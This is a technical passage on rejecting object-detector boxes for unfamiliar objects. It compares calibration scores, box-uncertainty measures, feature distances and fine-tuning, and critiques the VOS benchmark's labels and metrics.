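Predicted IoU ranks both giraffes above the loosely boxed horse, giving an AUROC of 0.5. The product of class score and predicted IoU ranks only one giraffe above that horse, because the other giraffe's low class score outweighs its high predicted IoU, and the AUROC is 0.75. The class score alone separates all the horses from all the giraffes. Multiplying it by predicted IoU makes rejection worse here, because this lowers the score of the loosely boxed horse more than that of the giraffe labelled "horse".

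The reverse can also happen. Suppose the mislabelled giraffe has a class score of 0.96 and a predicted IoU of 0.50. The class score now ranks it above both horses, and its AUROC falls to 0.5. The product is 0.48, just below the loose horse's 0.495, so the AUROC of the product rises to 1. In general, the product ranks a giraffe below a horse if

(giraffe's class score / horse's class score) × (giraffe's predicted IoU / horse's predicted IoU) < 1

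To improve on the class score, predicted IoU therefore has to be lower for confidently mislabelled giraffes than for horses, including horses with loose boxes.

Experiments confirm that a class score lowers the ranking of unfamiliar objects. When Kim and colleagues added an object-or-background classifier to OLN's second stage and combined all the scores by a geometric mean, average recall with 100 proposals fell from 32.7% to 27.3% on unknown classes. With a classifier in both stages, it fell to 26.5%, close to the 25.6% of a comparable detector that used only classifiers.

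Konan and colleagues used scores for each known class, which is closer to how an ordinary detector works. They split COCO into the same 20 known and 60 unknown classes, and the table gives AR@100 as a percentage.

| Score | Known classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| Centredness | 44.1 | 25.5 |
| Predicted IoU | 53.3 | 28.3 |
| Predicted IoU, improved choice of training examples | 53.6 | 30.2 |
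| Class score × predicted IoU, trained together | 63.5 | 26.9 |

Adding the class score raised recall by ten points on known classes and lowered it by three on unknown ones. Familiar objects scored further above background and unfamiliar ones scored closer to it, so the gap between the two groups probably widened. A wider gap would make unfamiliar objects easier to reject, and that benefit would come from the class score.

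The effect nearly disappeared on LVIS, where Konan and colleagues treated 1,103 classes as known and 100 as unknown. Recall on the unknown classes, now measured with 300 boxes per image, was 39.9% with predicted IoU and 39.3% with the product. With so many known classes, an unfamiliar object probably resembles at least one of them, so its class score stays high too.

Inkawhich and colleagues tested a detector that scores each box by a weighted average of a class score (object or background) and predicted fit. It uses the same weights in its training loss, and also trains on its own highest-scoring predictions as extra labels. As they raised the class score's weight from 0 to 0.5, AR at 100 on the 20 known classes rose at every step, from 58.9% to 62.8%, while on the unknown classes it fell at every step, from 38.9% to 29.6%. Giving overlap more weight at the expense of the class score may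 therefore make unfamiliar objects harder to reject.

### Uncertainty about the position of the box

High uncertainty about a box's position may also be a sign that the box is loose. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018) measured two kinds of uncertainty in a detector that finds vehicles in 3D laser scans.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of what the network has learned. To estimate it, Feng and colleagues ran the network 40 times on each scan, switching off some units at random in each run, and measured how much the predicted box moved. If three runs put the front of a car at 19.9, 20.0 and 20.1 metres, the variance is about 0.007. If they put it at 18, 20 and 22 metres, the variance is about 2.7. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the measurements, and the network learned to predict it as an extra output.

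Epistemic variance fell as the IoU of the boxes rose, so it reflected how well they fit. Aleatoric variance had little relation to IoU and mostly followed distance, with a correlation of 0.54, because distant cars reflect fewer laser points. Oksuz and colleagues used aleatoric variances to reject images, which may be one reason the variances worked less well than the class scores.

Feng and colleagues did not test unknown classes. They observed informally that false detections and large vehicles such as trucks, which were rare in the training data, often had high epistemic uncertainty about their class. Uncertainty about position was high for oddly shaped boxes, such as very short and tall ones. These observations do not show that a well-shaped box on an unfamiliar object would have an uncertain position.

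Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues (2026), in *Ev-YOLO*, obtain an uncertainty for the box from a single run. Their starting point, the detector YOLOv8, represents the distance to each side of a box by probabilities over 16 possible values. Ev-YOLO computes an amount of evidence for each value instead, and its uncertainty is

uncertainty = 16 / (16 + total evidence)

The uncertainty is 1 with no evidence and 0.25 with a total evidence of 48. Another measure can be the entropy of the 16 probabilities, which the original YOLOv8 also provides.

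Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues trained both detectors on KITTI, a set of driving scenes, and also tested them on two other sets, one with bad weather. AUROC, given here in percent, is the probability that an incorrect box has a higher uncertainty than a correct one, where a correct box has an IoU of at least 0.5. It does not compare familiar with unfamiliar objects.

| Detector and uncertainty | KITTI | MUSES (bad weather) | nuScenes |
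|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, entropy | 79.1 | 82.8 | 88.5 |
| Ev-YOLO, entropy | 94.4 | 98.2 | 97.9 |
| Ev-YOLO, evidence | 93.1 | 95.3 | 93.5 |

This is strong evidence that uncertainty about the box can reveal errors, and that training can improve it. The uncertainty also separated correct from incorrect boxes better on the new MUSES images than on KITTI, even though Ev-YOLO's AP at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 86.3 on KITTI to 6.7 on MUSES.

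The increase may reflect a change in the kinds of errors more than better uncertainty estimates. A box with an IoU of 0.48 counts as incorrect but looks much like a correct one, whereas a box on a patch of snow is easier to recognise as wrong. If bad weather adds more of these easily recognised errors, AUROC rises even if the estimates are no better. Ordinary YOLOv8 also improved on both new sets, and it gained more than Ev-YOLO on nuScenes.

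The tests covered only cars and pedestrians, which the detector had learned, so they measured the effect of domain shift, not of unknown classes. Some of the incorrect boxes may be on unfamiliar objects, but the results do not separate these from loose boxes on cars. Ev-YOLO's uncertainty at the true positions of objects also rose when Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues added noise to KITTI images, so a threshold on that uncertainty would reject some familiar cars in poor images.

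## What the rejection benchmarks measure

Most published results on rejecting unfamiliar boxes come from one benchmark, which Du and colleagues released with their VOS method. The benchmark's design affects whether a better-calibrated detector would appear to reject more of these boxes. Later audits also found many familiar objects in the set meant to contain only unfamiliar ones.

### The VOS benchmark

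The familiar classes are either the 20 in PASCAL VOC, such as person, horse and dining table, or the ten in the BDD100K driving scenes, such as car, pedestrian and traffic sign. The unfamiliar images come from COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of photographs. Du and colleagues checked these images by hand to exclude any that contained familiar classes.

A detector trained on the familiar classes runs on both familiar and unfamiliar images. It keeps a box only if the highest class probability exceeds a cut-off, chosen on familiar validation images to give the best balance of precision and recall. For the Faster R-CNN that Lee and colleagues tested, the cut-off was 0.57 on PASCAL VOC and 0.40 on BDD100K. With PASCAL VOC as the familiar dataset, this left 17,155 boxes on its images, 1,216 on the unfamiliar COCO images and 2,171 on the unfamiliar OpenImages images. With BDD100K, it left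 206,339 boxes on the familiar images, 2,382 on COCO and 1,312 on OpenImages.

The benchmarks label each remaining box as ID if its image is familiar and OOD if its image is unfamiliar, then compute AUROC and FPR95 from the acceptance scores of the two groups. When Du and colleagues used the detector's confidence as the acceptance score, AUROC ranged from 76% to 83% and FPR95 from 71% to 81% across the four pairings of familiar and unfamiliar images. These figures are the baseline that a better-calibrated confidence score would have to improve on.

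The labels depend on the image, not the box, so a box on a bush in a PASCAL VOC photograph counts as familiar. An overlap-calibrated detector should give that box a score near 0, but in the benchmark this low score would count as a failure to recognise a familiar object. The cut-off removes many such boxes, but not those with high confidence.

### Recalibration under a fixed cut-off

A strictly increasing function cannot change the AUROC of a given set of boxes, but it can change which boxes pass a fixed cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.57 and recalibration squares every score:

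| Boxes | Original scores | Squared scores |
|---|---|---|
| Four on horses | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.81, 0.64, 0.42 |
| Three on giraffes | 0.85, 0.62, 0.60 | 0.72, 0.38, 0.36 |

At first, all seven boxes pass the cut-off. The horse scores higher in ten of the 12 pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Keeping every horse means accepting one of the three giraffes, so FPR95 is 33%. Squaring the scores leaves only three horses and one giraffe above the cut-off. AUROC falls to 2/3, or 0.67, and FPR95 rises to 100%, although the boxes are in the same order and the detector reports two fewer giraffes.

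The reverse can make a calibration method look better than it is. If a detector's original scores were the squared ones, taking square roots would raise AUROC from 0.67 to 0.83, because the detector would report three giraffes instead of one, and the two added to the test are easy to reject.

If recalibration applies a single increasing function to every score, choosing the cut-off again solves the problem, because the same boxes then pass. Class-wise functions and retraining can change the order of the boxes, so a new cut-off is not enough for them. A fair comparison would also report how many boxes each detector keeps on familiar and unfamiliar images.

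The set of tested boxes does change in practice. Montoya and colleagues counted the unfamiliar images on which a detector trained on PASCAL VOC drew no box above the cut-off. These were 36% of the COCO images and 27% of the OpenImages images for an ordinary Faster R-CNN, and 33% and 24% for the version trained with VOS. VOS training improved AUROC, but the detector also drew boxes on more of the unfamiliar images, which AUROC does not penalise.

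### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar images

*Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu et al., 2025) checked the benchmark's OpenImages set with a detector trained on more than 500 classes. Of the 1,852 supposedly unfamiliar images, 104 contained a total of 220 familiar objects. These made up 12.75% (PASCAL VOC) and 13.77% (BDD100K) of the objects that the tested detectors found in the set.

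A detector that correctly accepts a car in one of these images gets a worse result. If a share q of the OOD boxes are really on familiar objects, and they score like other familiar boxes, then

measured AUROC = (1 − q) × true AUROC + q × 0.5

When q is 0.13, a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.85, and a perfect method would score only 0.935. Measured differences between methods are also 13% smaller than the true ones. When He and colleagues removed the affected images, FPR95 fell by almost ten points for PASCAL VOC and almost six for BDD100K.

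Montoya and colleagues inspected the unfamiliar images by hand and found people or parts of people in 106 and dining tables in 142. Many of the tables had been overlooked because only the objects on them, such as forks and pizza, were labeled.

The familiar images contain the opposite error. In the test images, He and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the objects in PASCAL VOC and 4% of those in BDD100K belong to unfamiliar classes, such as penguins and camels. Under FPR95, a method can reject only 5% of the supposedly familiar boxes, so a perfect method could use nearly all of that 5% on correctly rejecting unfamiliar objects.

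He and colleagues also recommend reporting results without familiar objects that look unusual, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. Leaving these out lowered FPR95 from 54% to 45% for one feature-based method and from 72% to 68% for confidence. This is harder to justify as a correction, because a detector should still accept an unusual-looking bird as a bird.

### Near, far and farther objects

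Montoya and colleagues removed the images that contained familiar objects, added new images, and sorted them by similarity to the familiar classes. For PASCAL VOC, the "near" images contain objects such as zebras, foxes and laptops, which resemble horses, dogs and televisions. The "far" images contain less similar objects. The images used with BDD100K form a third group, "farther", because everyday photographs differ so much from driving scenes. The new benchmark has 7,767 images in six sets.

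They also used the labelled boxes of the unfamiliar objects, which the original benchmark ignores. A detection matches an object if their IoU is at least 0.5. An unfamiliar object can be flagged as unknown, accepted as a known class or left without a matching box. The table gives results in percent for Faster R-CNN on the COCO images, with confidence as the acceptance score. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

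| Split | AUROC | FPR95 | Flagged as unknown | Accepted as a known class | No matching box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 73.8 | 88.3 | 10.2 | 33.5 | 56.3 |
| Far | 77.3 | 88.0 | 5.2 | 15.2 | 79.6 |
| Farther | 80.0 | 77.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 94.8 |

The detector accepted a third of the near out-of-distribution objects as known classes but only 3% of the farther ones, while AUROC differed by only six points between the two groups. The AUROC calculation excluded most of the out-of-distribution objects because no predicted box matched them.

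A high AUROC therefore does not show that a system found the unfamiliar objects. RT-DETR, a fast transformer-based detector, reached an AUROC of 99.7% on the farther OpenImages set with a distance between image features as the acceptance score, but it flagged only 14.9% of the labelled unfamiliar objects as unknown. It accepted practically none of them as a known class, so it would rarely report an unknown obstacle as a car or pedestrian, but it would often fail to warn a driver that the obstacle was there.

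Averaged over detectors, the systems flagged about 14% of near objects as unknown, compared with 3% to 9% of farther ones, depending on the kind of acceptance score. Near objects were thus easier to find, but detectors also confused them with known classes more often. This weakens the case for rejecting unfamiliar objects by how well their boxes fit, because a zebra labelled "horse" is the kind of error that a better score most needs to catch, and a detector trained on horses probably boxes zebras fairly well. However, recall at an IoU of 0.5 is only a rough guide to fit, so these results do not show how tight the boxes were.

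### Counting open-set errors

Other benchmarks count open-set errors, in which a detector reports an unfamiliar object as a known class. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani, 2022) examines the two usual measures. Absolute open-set error is the number of these errors. Wilderness impact is that number divided by the number of all other detections of known classes, correct or not. If a detector outputs 10 boxes on unfamiliar objects, 80 correct boxes and 20 other false positives, its absolute open-set error is 10 and its wilderness impact is 10/100 = 0.1.

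Absolute open-set error and wilderness impact each describe a detector at one confidence threshold. Studies commonly compute absolute open-set error for all boxes with a confidence of at least 0.05, and wilderness impact at the threshold where the detector finds 80% of the familiar objects. When Hosoya and colleagues varied the threshold, the ranking of the methods changed under both measures.

Recalibrating a detector by squaring all its scores lowers absolute open-set error at a cut-off of 0.05, because only boxes that originally scored at least 0.22 still pass. Wilderness impact stays the same, because its threshold moves with the scores to keep recall at 80%. A fall in absolute open-set error alone therefore doesn't show that calibration improved the separation of known from unknown objects.

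Neither measure counts familiar objects wrongly flagged as unknown. Hosoya and colleagues prefer average precision (AP) for unknown objects, but it requires a list of everything that counts as an object, and people may disagree about whether a car's tyre is one. They avoid this disagreement by restricting the unknown classes to a broad category that also contains the known ones, such as animals or traffic signs. On these tests, three specialised methods, including VOS, did no better overall than an ordinary detector that separated known from unknown boxes using an uncertainty computed from its class scores.

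In *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021) distinguish classes that appear unlabelled in the training images from classes that do not appear at all. A detector learns to ignore the first kind as background, so only the second kind tests its response to something new. To build such a test, the researchers treat some labelled classes as unknown and delete every training image that contains them. This gives 15 known and five unknown classes in PASCAL VOC, and 50 known and 30 unknown in COCO.

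This design suits the study of calibration because known and unknown objects come from the same collection, can appear in the same photograph, and all have labelled boxes. Researchers could use the same test images to measure how closely scores match overlap on known classes, how well boxes fit unknown objects, and how well detectors reject those objects.

### Ranking a box against similar boxes

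Lee and colleagues use the ranking within size groups as part of a statistical test. The test starts by assuming that a box covers a familiar object, and rejects the box if its acceptance score would be unusually low for a familiar object of similar size and border contact.

The method sorts boxes into eight groups, by four levels of size and by whether they touch the border, and ranks each new box among familiar reference boxes from its own group:

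rank = (1 + number of reference boxes with the same score or lower) / (number of reference boxes + 1)

If a group has 199 reference boxes and three of them score no higher than the new box, the new box's rank is 4/200 = 0.02, so a test at the 5% level rejects it. If the reference boxes are statistically interchangeable with new familiar boxes, the test wrongly rejects at most 5% of familiar boxes in every group, whatever acceptance score it uses. The reference boxes came from the detector's training images, so this guarantee is not strict. For Faster R-CNN, the measured rate of wrong rejections ranged from 0.8% to 7.5% across the groups.

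A single threshold can produce very different error rates for different groups of boxes. In the artificial example where ranking by size raised AUROC from 71% to 92%, a threshold that keeps 95% of all familiar boxes rejects about 10% of the small familiar boxes and no large boxes, familiar or unfamiliar. On real images, a threshold on Faster R-CNN's confidence that kept 95% of familiar boxes overall also rejected 12.9% of those in the worst group on PASCAL VOC and 46.0% of those in the worst group on BDD100K.

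### One calibration curve for all boxes

A calibration function fitted to all boxes has a similar weakness, because it doesn't account for their size. Suppose large boxes with a score of 0.8 have an average IoU of 0.9, and equally many small boxes with that score have an average IoU of 0.7. The overall average is 0.8, so the detector appears perfectly calibrated, although the score is too low for the large boxes and too high for the small ones.

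Fitting a separate function for each size would correct this, but it could make rejection worse. Small boxes tend to have lower IoUs, so scores that follow IoU are lower for small familiar objects. Suppose large horses now score 0.90 and small horses 0.70, and giraffes score 0.10 less than horses of the same size. Large giraffes then score 0.80, which is higher than small horses. With equal numbers in all four groups, AUROC is 0.75, even though the scores perfectly separate horses from giraffes of the same size.

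Ranking each box within its size group would raise AUROC to 1 in this example. But a rank does not estimate IoU, so a system that needs both an IoU estimate and out-of-distribution detection would have to keep two separate scores.

Ranking may help confidence scores less than this example suggests. When Lee and colleagues measured distances between the detector's raw class outputs, ranking within groups lowered AUROC slightly, from 78.0% to 76.9% on PASCAL VOC and from 86.8% to 84.1% on BDD100K. The large gains came from image features at an earlier stage of the network.

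### Feature distances

Lee and colleagues' acceptance score, PLUM, uses the last layer of the backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into general features. It averages the features inside the box, scales the result to unit length and measures its Mahalanobis distance from the average of each known class. This distance accounts for how much the features normally vary in each direction. PLUM then takes the distance to the nearest class, corrects it for box size within each group and ranks it. It requires no retraining and no unfamiliar examples.

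The table compares PLUM with other acceptance scores for Faster R-CNN. It gives AUROC in percent, with the familiar images named first and the unfamiliar ones second.

| Acceptance score | VOC / COCO | VOC / OpenImages | BDD100K / COCO | BDD100K / OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 83.2 | 81.4 | 75.9 | 77.1 |
| Distance to nearest familiar examples | 84.7 | 82.0 | 90.1 | 90.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance, late layer | 58.0 | 55.4 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
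| VOS | 89.6 | 85.7 | 86.5 | 88.7 |
| SAFE | 78.6 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 95.3 |
| PLUM | 91.5 | 94.5 | 95.1 | 97.5 |

SAFE trains a small extra network on features from the detector. The VOS results come from a retrained detector with its own boxes and cut-off, so they are not measured on exactly the same test boxes as the other results.

PLUM also lowered FPR95 considerably. With PASCAL VOC as the familiar set, it fell from 72% with confidence to 44% with PLUM on the COCO images, and from 75% to 29% on the OpenImages ones.

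The choice of layer accounts for much of the gain. On PASCAL VOC, the ranked distance had an average AUROC of 93.0% at the last backbone layer but only 65.0% at the last hidden layer before the class outputs. Lee and colleagues explain that the later layers serve only to handle the known classes, so training does not encourage them to preserve what distinguishes a giraffe from a horse. If that is right, recalibrating the final scores cannot restore much of the useful evidence, because the scores no longer reflect it. A classifier trained on a later layer might still recover information that a simple distance misses, though.

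Feature distances beat confidence only on some detectors. In tests by Montoya and colleagues with PASCAL VOC as the familiar set, YOLOv8's confidence reached an AUROC of 81% to 85% on the four near and far sets, and no alternative beat it by more than one point. For RT-DETR trained on driving scenes, confidence reached 79% and 85% on the two unfamiliar sets, while the Mahalanobis distance exceeded 99% on both.

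### Recognising the collection instead of the object

Familiar and unfamiliar images in the VOS benchmark come from different collections, so a score can separate them without using the objects in them. To test for this, Lee and colleagues placed boxes on empty background in both kinds of image. A score that responds only to objects should have an AUROC of 50% on these boxes.

Confidence stayed within about six points of 50% on all four pairings, while SAFE was up to 44 points away. In another test, Lee and colleagues took the boxes of familiar classes from COCO instead of PASCAL VOC, so that they came from the same collection as the unfamiliar objects. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28 points and PLUM's by less than one, while the AUROC for confidence rose by two. Much of SAFE's apparent success therefore came from recognising the source of the photographs.

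PLUM also had this problem, reaching 73.5% on the empty background boxes when PASCAL VOC was paired with OpenImages. Its AUROC of 94.5% on the same pairing is higher than the 93.5% that a perfect method could reach if 13% of the boxes counted as unfamiliar were on familiar objects and scored like other familiar boxes. Either the share is below 13% for Faster R-CNN's boxes, or PLUM gives lower scores to familiar objects from another collection.

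Lee and colleagues also cite an analysis in which VOS lost most of its advantage when familiar and unfamiliar objects both came from COCO. Gains on the original benchmark are therefore weak evidence of better rejection unless they persist when both kinds of object come from the same dataset.

### External vision models

A second model with broader knowledge can check the detector's labels. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses SAM3, a large vision model that finds objects matching a text prompt. If the detector labels an elephant "cow", the method prompts SAM3 with "cow" and rejects the detector's box if SAM3 finds no cow that overlaps it enough. The paper computes AUROC by varying the threshold on SAM3's confidence.

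Of the methods that need no training on the familiar images, this one ranked first on all four of the benchmark's pairings. The comparison covered only the first 400 images of each set, or 200 for BDD100K.

The method worked best when it required an IoU of only 0.1 between SAM3's box and the detector's, but Görnhardt and colleagues warn that this threshold may suit the benchmark better than real use. Familiar and unfamiliar objects never appear in the same image in the benchmark, so a loose match carries little risk. In a real photograph, SAM3's box on a horse might overlap the detector's box on a neighbouring giraffe enough to confirm the wrong label.

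SAM3 was presumably trained on many of the classes that are new to the detector. Its success shows that outside knowledge helps with rejection, but is not evidence of how well the detector's own scores can work for rejection.

### Fine-tuning on look-alikes

He and colleagues trained a detector directly to ignore objects that resemble the known classes. They used a language model to list similar categories, checked the list by hand, and collected about 2,000 images. They then continued training YOLOv10 on these and the original images, treating everything in the new images as background. This gives look-alikes a target score of 0, as overlap calibration does for a box that contains no object from a known class.

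The table shows how many boxes the detectors drew on two new sets of about 1,000 photographs each. None of the photographs contains a familiar object, so every box is an error, which He and colleagues call a hallucination. The filter rejects boxes whose features are far from those of familiar examples.

| Familiar classes | Unfamiliar images | Original detector | Filter only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
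|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | Near | 708 | 297 | 145 | 78 |
| BDD100K | Far | 641 | 290 | 136 | 83 |
| PASCAL VOC | Near | 991 | 424 | 364 | 195 |
| PASCAL VOC | Far | 431 | 176 | 140 | 87 |

On BDD100K, fine-tuning alone removed 79% of the hallucinated boxes, the filter alone removed 56%, and the two together removed 88%. A later version of the work, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026), reports a 91% reduction for a YOLO detector on BDD100K and extends the method to Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR.

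The reduction came with a loss of about one point of AP on familiar objects. But AP depends on the order of the scores, so it would not show a general drop in confidence that pushed both familiar and unfamiliar boxes below a fixed cut-off. Counting the familiar objects still detected at that cut-off would show how much of the reduction came from better separation between familiar and unfamiliar objects.

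FPR95 can also mislead when a detector changes, as these counts show. On the near images for BDD100K, the filter accepted 297 of the original detector's 708 boxes, or 42%. After fine-tuning, it accepted 78 of 145, or 54%. The filter became worse by this measure because fine-tuning had already removed many of the boxes that were easy to reject. Yet the number of unfamiliar objects reported as known classes fell by almost three-quarters.
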